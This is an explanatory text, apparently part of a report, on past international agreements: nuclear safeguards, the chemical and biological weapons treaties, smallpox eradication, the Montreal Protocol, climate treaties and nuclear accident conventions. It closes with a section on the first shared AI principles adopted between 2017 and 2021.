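If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for, perhaps because of a measuring error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA counts about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so one missing kilogram is not alarming. But a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with a measuring error of 1 percent could lose track of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

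The IAEA's inspection system is small for what it covers. The agency has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants were told that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. The IAEA can manage with fewer partly because its inspectors track the nuclear material rather than watch everything the staff do. They also check much less in the five nuclear-weapon states, which open only selected facilities to them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), cites this system as one model for limiting the computing power used to train AI.

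### What inspectors missed in Iraq

An audit of declared material can miss a programme that a government never declares. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and its declared material had passed inspection. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it used giant electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used but most experts considered obsolete. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying this equipment away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

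Iraq had done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had looked only at the parts of the site where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. It hoped to finish before the IAEA could respond.

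The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared material, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

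The Additional Protocol makes a repeat of Iraq's deception much harder, but it is voluntary. More than 140 countries have adopted it. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in 2021. In June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran announced that it was ending its cooperation with the IAEA and removed monitoring cameras from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech. Inspectors can report that a government has shut them out, but they can't force it to let them back in.

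### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

Governments went furthest with biological and chemical weapons, which they banned for everyone, including the great powers. Each ban has its own treaty, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed; in force** | 1972; 1975 | 1993; 1997 |
| **Declarations** | Voluntary in law; governments agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year | Compulsory, covering weapons, weapons factories and relevant civilian plants |
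| **Routine inspections** | None | At weapons sites and civilian plants |
| **If a member suspects cheating** | It can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have a veto | It can demand an inspection anywhere in the other country |
| **Trade with non-members** | No special limits | Bans or restrictions on listed chemicals |
| **Staff** | A support unit of a few people | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own inspectors |

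The Biological Weapons Convention bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Governments accepted it without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, when its officials considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western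 scientists believed it. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample is enough to start again. But the deception would have been harder to keep up. When American and British experts toured Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that was difficult to explain as vaccine work. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Governments drafted an inspection system for it from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence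 laboratories.

By the time governments finished the chemical treaty, Soviet policy on inspections had changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was loosening secrecy at home and badly wanted to cut military spending. In a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of land-based missiles, he agreed to let American inspectors visit Soviet bases and station themselves outside a missile factory. The Soviet Union also accepted the principle of inspecting suspected chemical weapons sites.

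The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Inspectors watch members destroy their weapons and visit civilian plants that make or use listed chemicals. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse, although it may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's governing council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its members vote against it.

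The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules gave countries a reason to join, regardless of their views on disarmament. Members may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list of chemicals, including an ingredient of ballpoint ink that can be made into mustard gas. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty because they expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved it five days before it came into force. The treaty had 193 members in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

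Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017; the United States had about 28,000 and finished in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, mainly because burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely was slow and expensive. Even so, inspectors confirmed that both countries had destroyed all their declared stocks, while no nuclear treaty has come close to eliminating either country's nuclear weapons.

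Countries have broken the treaty since, and Syria is the clearest case. It joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Inspectors soon suspected that Syria had not declared everything, and international investigators found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors could search freely only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, and in August it confirmed that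 42 bombs had been destroyed.

Britain accuses Russia of more serious breaches. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* lists nerve agent attacks in England in 2018 and on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all this. Britain has asked the OPCW to identify who is responsible in Ukraine, but it has not used a challenge inspection against Russia. No member used one against any country in the treaty's first 25 years. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused.

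Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two treaties' results. The Soviet Union no longer existed when the chemical treaty opened for signature, and Russia needed foreign money to destroy its stocks. Chemical weapons also require tonnes of ingredients that inspectors can trace, whereas a few grams of bacteria can start a biological arsenal. But when a government cheated under the chemical treaty, an organisation with trained staff could check its declaration against the evidence, while under the biological treaty other countries had to rely on a leak and a defector.

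### New START expires

The superpowers limited their long-range nuclear missiles in a separate series of treaties that began in 1972. At first they avoided the inspection problem by limiting things satellites could count, such as missile silos. Later treaties also limited warheads, and these needed inspectors because satellites cannot see warheads inside a missile. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

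New START weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

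New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal limits for the first time in more than half a century. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Such restraint can last for a while, but without inspections each side depends on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is keeping to the limits.

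Replacing the treaty is harder because there are now three main competitors. The American government wants China in any new agreement, since China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China replies that the United States and Russia, which each have several thousand, should cut first. Each position is reasonable from that government's point of view. The United States would be bound by a two-country limit while China caught up, and China would be held in third place by a limit at today's levels.

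Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the three countries have held similar talks with Britain and France since 2010 with few results. Less ambitious measures have lasted better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches. China also voluntarily warned the United States before firing test missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

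The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. Its members met for four weeks in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Iran also wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards, while Western governments pointed out that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

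The treaty remains in force without a final document, and the next conference is due in 2031. The dispute over Iran is more worrying than the missing document, because countries accept inspections partly to reassure their rivals and have less reason to do so if those rivals may attack anyway. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together in New York to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

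### A shared fear

The rivals who made these agreements never settled their disagreement over how people should live. The Soviet Union was a one-party state that owned the factories and restricted religion, while the United States defended elections and private property. In June 1963, Kennedy said that if the two countries could not end their differences, they could at least "help make the world safe for diversity" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy’s Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963*). Khrushchev admired the speech, and the test ban followed within two months.

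The United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear war. In 1985 Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Gorbachev, a communist, and Reagan, a conservative, could each accept that statement for his own reasons. Trump, Putin and Xi later repeated it in Shenzhen.

Fear of nuclear war was enough to bring the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a hotline and on a test ban that each could monitor from its own territory. Inspections were harder to agree on because the two societies differed in their openness. The United States already published much of what inspectors would see, while the Soviet government relied on secrecy to control its own people and to hide its military weakness. It opened its missile bases to American inspectors only after Gorbachev had begun to relax that secrecy for reasons of his own.

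## Ozone, climate, disease and nuclear accidents, 1966-2015

While the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over missiles, they also helped rid the world of smallpox. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*.

### Smallpox

The worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox began in 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to the World Health Organization (WHO), quoting Thomas Jefferson in support. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936. Other countries approved the proposal, partly because they were glad to have the Soviet Union back in the WHO after years of absence, but they gave the campaign little money.

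A serious plan to eradicate smallpox came to a vote in 1966. It needed 58 votes to get an annual budget of $2.4 million and received 60, as Henderson and Klepac recount in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013). The doubters had good reason, because campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and a far more expensive one against malaria was in trouble.

The United States joined the smallpox campaign almost by accident. American officials were planning measles vaccinations in West Africa, but measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not afford to continue on their own. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents a dose. D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, proposed a programme against both diseases in 18 countries, and President Lyndon Johnson approved $35 million for it. The WHO then put Henderson in charge of the worldwide campaign. The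 Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine.

At first the WHO aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in each country against smallpox, but in crowded regions the virus could still spread among the rest. William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, was short of vaccine, so his teams looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, so that the virus had nobody left to infect. This method, called ring vaccination, suited smallpox well because the disease causes an obvious rash, does not live in animals, and spreads slowly enough for vaccinators to get ahead of it.

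Finding smallpox cases took most of the work. In Indonesia, health workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked who had it. In India, 130,000 workers searched villages, and eventually every house, because official reports arrived too late. Henderson gave better vaccine even more credit than the searches. In 1967, perhaps 80 percent of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard. The last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977.

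As long as smallpox survived anywhere, travellers could carry it to other countries, so those that had been free of it for decades still had to vaccinate their people. Eradication saved industrialised countries about $350 million a year in vaccination costs alone, according to *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*. They could therefore save money by helping poorer countries eliminate the disease.

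Scott Barrett modelled disease eradication as an assurance game. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) presents a version of his model in which a country that eliminates the disease alone loses, because the cost exceeds what it gains while the virus survives elsewhere. If every other country has eliminated the disease, the last country gets an extra benefit from doing so that outweighs the cost. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes a harder case, in which the world would gain from elimination in the last infected country but that country would not. Other countries must then pay or pressure it to act.

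Such payments could be small in the smallpox campaign. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports Henderson as saying that most infected countries spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control. The two superpowers also did not have to trust each other in general to cooperate, and the campaign went ahead while the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon.

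### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus causes tumours in hamsters, colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have respected it. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and anyone who ignored the letter risked losing grants and reputation.

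About 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with precautions matched to the level of risk, from minimal to high. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while high-risk work needed sealed laboratories with filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

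In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Grading made this easy, because officials could move one kind of experiment to a lower level without renegotiating the whole agreement.

The organisers had kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Journalists attended, but the public had almost no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to experts deciding such matters for its residents and temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The narrow agenda helped the scientists to agree, because they could all want to prevent laboratory accidents even if they disagreed about whether people should redesign life. But their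 agreement did nothing to restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which was beginning to use the same techniques.

### The ozone warning

The warning about the ozone layer came from theory. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and eye disease.

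CFC makers replied that nobody had measured any such loss. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if science proved them harmful, but meanwhile campaigned against controls. American consumers stopped buying many aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. European governments did less, partly to protect British and French producers. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. When the threat of further American rules faded around 1980, companies cut back their search for substitutes.

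In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to reduce CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this loss, which became known as the ozone hole.

The hole alarmed the public, but scientists still disagreed about its cause, and some blamed winds or the solar cycle. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before aircraft measurements that strongly linked the hole to chlorine became public. The negotiators therefore acted before they had proof, and DeSombre points out that they were also unsure how much it would cost to replace CFCs.

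Industry's position had changed by then. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also feared that Congress would restrict them alone, so they preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. The companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, as Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), so a ban would open a new market for them as it closed the old one.

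American officials also expected to prevent so many cancers that the cuts would be worthwhile even if no other country joined, as Cass Sunstein explains in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). This incentive to act alone made the ozone layer an easier problem than a pure prisoner's dilemma. President Ronald Reagan, who generally disliked environmental regulation, overruled advisers who opposed the treaty.

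### Controls that tightened

The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts and gave its members a way to increase them.

| Meeting | What richer countries agreed to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| **Montreal, 1987** | Freeze use at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998 |
| **London, 1990** | Stop production and use by 2000 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | Stop by 1996, with small exceptions for essential uses |

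Expert panels reviewed the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members could then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote was enough, and it bound even the countries that voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which countries could decline to ratify.

The limits applied to consumption as well as production. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing its own factories and buying CFCs from abroad.

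Developing countries had ten more years to make each cut. China and India still refused to join at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should not expect poorer ones to pay for expensive substitutes. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching. They offered to increase the fund by half if China and India joined, and both soon did. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

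The two sides never agreed on why rich countries should pay, but they could agree on the payments because the treaty left that question open. Many developing countries considered the payments a matter of justice. The American government wanted to avoid admitting a general debt and insisted on a clause under which the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

### How the trade ban worked

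The Montreal Protocol also bans trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a game to show why such a ban can matter so much. They chose the game's numbers for a laboratory experiment, so the numbers are not estimates of the real CFC market.

Five countries each decide whether to join an agreement to cut pollution. Every country that joins gives a benefit of 2 to each of the five, including itself. A country that stays out saves 5. Each country also gains 3 from free trade with each partner. All five trade with one another unless the agreement bans trade between members and outsiders.

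| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No trade ban: join** | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| **No trade ban: stay out** | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| **Trade ban: join** | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| **Trade ban: stay out** | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the ban, a country always gets 3 more by staying out than by joining, so nobody joins. Each country gets 17, although each would get 22 if they all joined.

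With the ban in place and three other countries already members, a fourth country that joins gets 8 from the four members' cuts and 9 from trade with the other three, for a total of 17. If it stays out, it saves 5 and gets 6 from the members' cuts and 3 from trade with the one remaining outsider, for a total of 14, so it should join. If only two others have joined, joining yields 12 and staying out yields 15, so it should wait.

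The trade ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point, but everyone can still get stuck below that point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany, in groups of five. When any one player could impose the ban on the whole group, 19 of 20 groups tried it, and four of those failed to cooperate. When the ban took effect only after three players had committed to joining, almost every group that tried it succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg also reduced the value of trade from 3 to 1, so that joining was worthwhile only if all four others joined. Fewer than half of the groups then succeeded when one player could impose the ban.

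The Montreal Protocol had a similar safeguard. It could come into force only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. It came into force in January 1989.

Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) examines the dates on which countries ratified the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as evidence that early members caused other countries to join because of the trade ban. According to Barrett, members never had to use the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because cutting off trade with outsiders would also have protected members' industries from losing business to them.

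The ban probably mattered less to China and India, which had large home markets and held out until they were offered money. It is therefore hard to say how much of the treaty's success was due to the ban and how much to the fund, the cheap substitutes or the American interest in acting first. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* also mentions the fear of skin cancer, which made the danger easy to explain.

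### What the treaty achieved

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries were due to finish phasing out CFCs by 2010. The world has now phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). Old refrigerators and foam still leak some of them.

The ozone layer has been recovering since about 2000. The ozone deficit in the Antarctic hole peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons in 1990-2010, according to the WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2026). Weather explains part of the difference in any single year, but the head of the WMO expects a full recovery within decades, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026).

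Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The treaty has no inspectors comparable to the IAEA's, but monitoring stations outside China had detected the increase, much as air sampling can reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere.

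CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to. Kyoto was the first treaty to require emission cuts to protect the climate.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets and timetables like Montreal's but lacked its incentives. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5 percent on average between 2008 and 2012 and set no limits for developing countries. Cutting carbon dioxide meant changing how whole economies produced electricity, steel, transport and food, whereas replacing CFCs had affected only a few industries.

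Staying out of Kyoto carried no comparable penalty. The United States signed but never ratified, because its politicians objected to the cost and to the lack of limits on China and India. Members could also avoid punishment for missing their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser target for that period or leave. Canada promised to cut emissions by 6 percent from their 1990 level, but by 2005 they had risen by 25 percent. It withdrew before it faced any penalty.

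Barrett doubts that negotiators could have solved this by copying the trade ban. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making almost any product emits some carbon, and the amount may differ greatly between two identical products. A ban broad enough to hurt outsiders would also hurt the countries imposing it and might start a trade war. His argument is weaker against a tax on imports of a few products, such as steel and cement, which is more practical than a general ban. The European Union has since begun to charge one.

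Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member, rich or poor, sets its own target instead of negotiating it with the others. Each must submit a plan, report on its progress and submit a new plan every five years, but is not obliged to achieve the plan. These terms brought in almost every country, including China and India. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, with no penalty under the agreement.

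Keohane (2016) wrote soon after the Paris Agreement that the UN climate talks had so far had little real effect on emissions. Solar power and batteries have become much cheaper since then, which has slowed the growth of emissions, but only part of the credit belongs to the agreement. Paris won wide support because it let members decide how much to do, whereas Kyoto required more than some members were willing to do.

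Some countries also took different positions on the two problems. Orszag and Dinan (2008) observe in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States led on ozone but resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant on ozone but supported limits for the climate. Sunstein's explanation is that each government compared its own costs and benefits. At least for the United States, this fits better than an explanation based on national attitudes to nature, which cannot easily account for both positions.

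### Three nuclear accidents

After nuclear accidents, governments also found it easier to agree on cheap measures than on expensive ones.

| Accident | Harm to other countries | International response |
|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, United States, 1979** | None of significance | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
| **Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986** | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
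| **Fukushima, Japan, 2011** | Small, because most of the fallout went over the Pacific | A non-binding action plan |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a reactor core to partly melt. About 140,000 people left the area, though very little radiation escaped. The American government tightened its rules, and power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other countries studied the accident and improved their training. The IAEA began sending experts to review plants, but only when a government invited them. Few governments saw a need for a treaty, because the United States could correct most of the faults itself.

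Chernobyl showed that national rules could not ensure that a country would warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident. A reactor exploded there on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. Neighbouring countries had lost time they could have used to warn people about contaminated milk and vegetables.

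The IAEA could act quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency had lawyers and nuclear experts on its staff. In the two years before Chernobyl, it had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and giving emergency help, so negotiators had texts to build on. They finished the drafts in about four weeks that summer. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to repair his country's reputation, supported the effort, and Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly frank account of the accident in Vienna in August.

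Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) deals with emergency help. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three countries and came into force a month later.

### What a state must report

The Centre for International Law's text of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires countries to give notice of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has reached or may reach another country in amounts that could affect safety there. It covers all nuclear reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive materials in medicine, industry and spacecraft.

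The state must immediately tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can do so directly or through the agency. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

- the plant or activity involved, the cause and how the accident may develop;
- the amount, type and height of the radioactive release;
- the weather and the results of radiation measurements;
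- the steps it is taking to protect people outside the site, and how the release will probably behave over time.

It must update this information until the emergency ends and answer other countries' questions as far as it reasonably can. Each member also names an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and lets the state that had the accident judge whether the release could matter abroad. The IAEA passes on reports, but the convention gives it no power to investigate a government that fails to report, and sets no penalty for that failure. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. The duty to report might not cover an accident like Three Mile Island, so other countries could miss a useful warning about a fault in their own reactors.

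Even so, the duty is as easy to accept as the hotline was, and a government receives its neighbours' warnings in return. A large release is also hard to hide, and the Soviet government had just failed to hide the one from Chernobyl.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident was as severe as Chernobyl on the official scale. Governments already had rules on notification and assistance, but many old reactors were still poorly protected against rare disasters. That September the IAEA's members adopted an action plan that encouraged, but did not oblige, countries to test their plants and invite outside reviews.

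Switzerland then tried to make part of this binding. It proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, so that countries would have to bring existing plants closer to the safety standards for new ones. The United States and Russia, which both had many old reactors, opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the treaty's members settled for a declaration that owners should make such improvements where they were "reasonably practicable".

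## The first shared principles for AI, 2017-2022

In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA in 1975. Those precautions soon became conditions for American research funding, but the 23 principles the AI researchers produced were voluntary. Companies, governments and UN agencies then wrote many lists of their own. None of the main texts is legally binding, though nearly every government had endorsed at least one list by the end of 2021.

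| Text | Who agreed to it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar AI Principles, 2017** | Individual researchers, executives and members of the public | No monitoring |
| **OECD AI Principles, May 2019** | 42 governments, mostly of rich democracies | Policy reviews and a public catalogue; revised in 2024 |
| **Beijing AI Principles, May 2019** | Chinese universities, research institutes and technology companies | No outside monitoring |
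| **G20 AI Principles, June 2019** | Governments of large economies, including the United States, China and Russia | Mostly through the OECD |
| **UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021** | UNESCO's 193 member states, which did not then include the United States | Assessments of how ready each country is, and regular forums |

### Asilomar, the OECD and Beijing

The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with dangerous technologies, organised the 2017 meeting. AI researchers and scholars of catastrophic risk attended, and all three founders of a Cambridge centre that studies such risks gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017). The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

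The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover research, ethics and longer-term dangers. Under these principles, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself should be under strict controls, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should benefit all humanity rather than one state or company. Highly autonomous AI should follow "human values", but another principle treats the choice of values as a subject for research, so the signers had not yet agreed what those values were.

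More than 5,700 people have signed, including Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who have both since run companies that compete to build the most powerful AI.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, wrote the first AI principles that governments adopted together. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its decisions. Systems should be secure and safe, and the organisations that build and run them should be accountable. The OECD also keeps a catalogue of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which governments can use to compare their policies but which does not oblige them to act.

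A month later the G20 governments adopted the five principles, including the phrase "democratic values". China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted the same wording as the United States and Germany, though they probably did not all mean the same thing by it.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence produced the Beijing principles with two leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles also mention privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. They are closer to the Asilomar principles than the OECD's are, because they warn against a harmful AI race and call for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers shared those worries in 2019. The science ministry and the city government supported the project, but the principles are weaker evidence about the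 Chinese state because they put no duty on the police or the army.

### UNESCO's 193 members

UNESCO set out to include the countries that had no seat at the OECD or the G20. UNESCO's member states asked for a text in 2019. Government-nominated experts negotiated a draft online in April and June 2021, in meetings with around 300 participants, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). The member states approved the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by acclamation, without a counted vote, on 23 November 2021. Britain and China both supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021).

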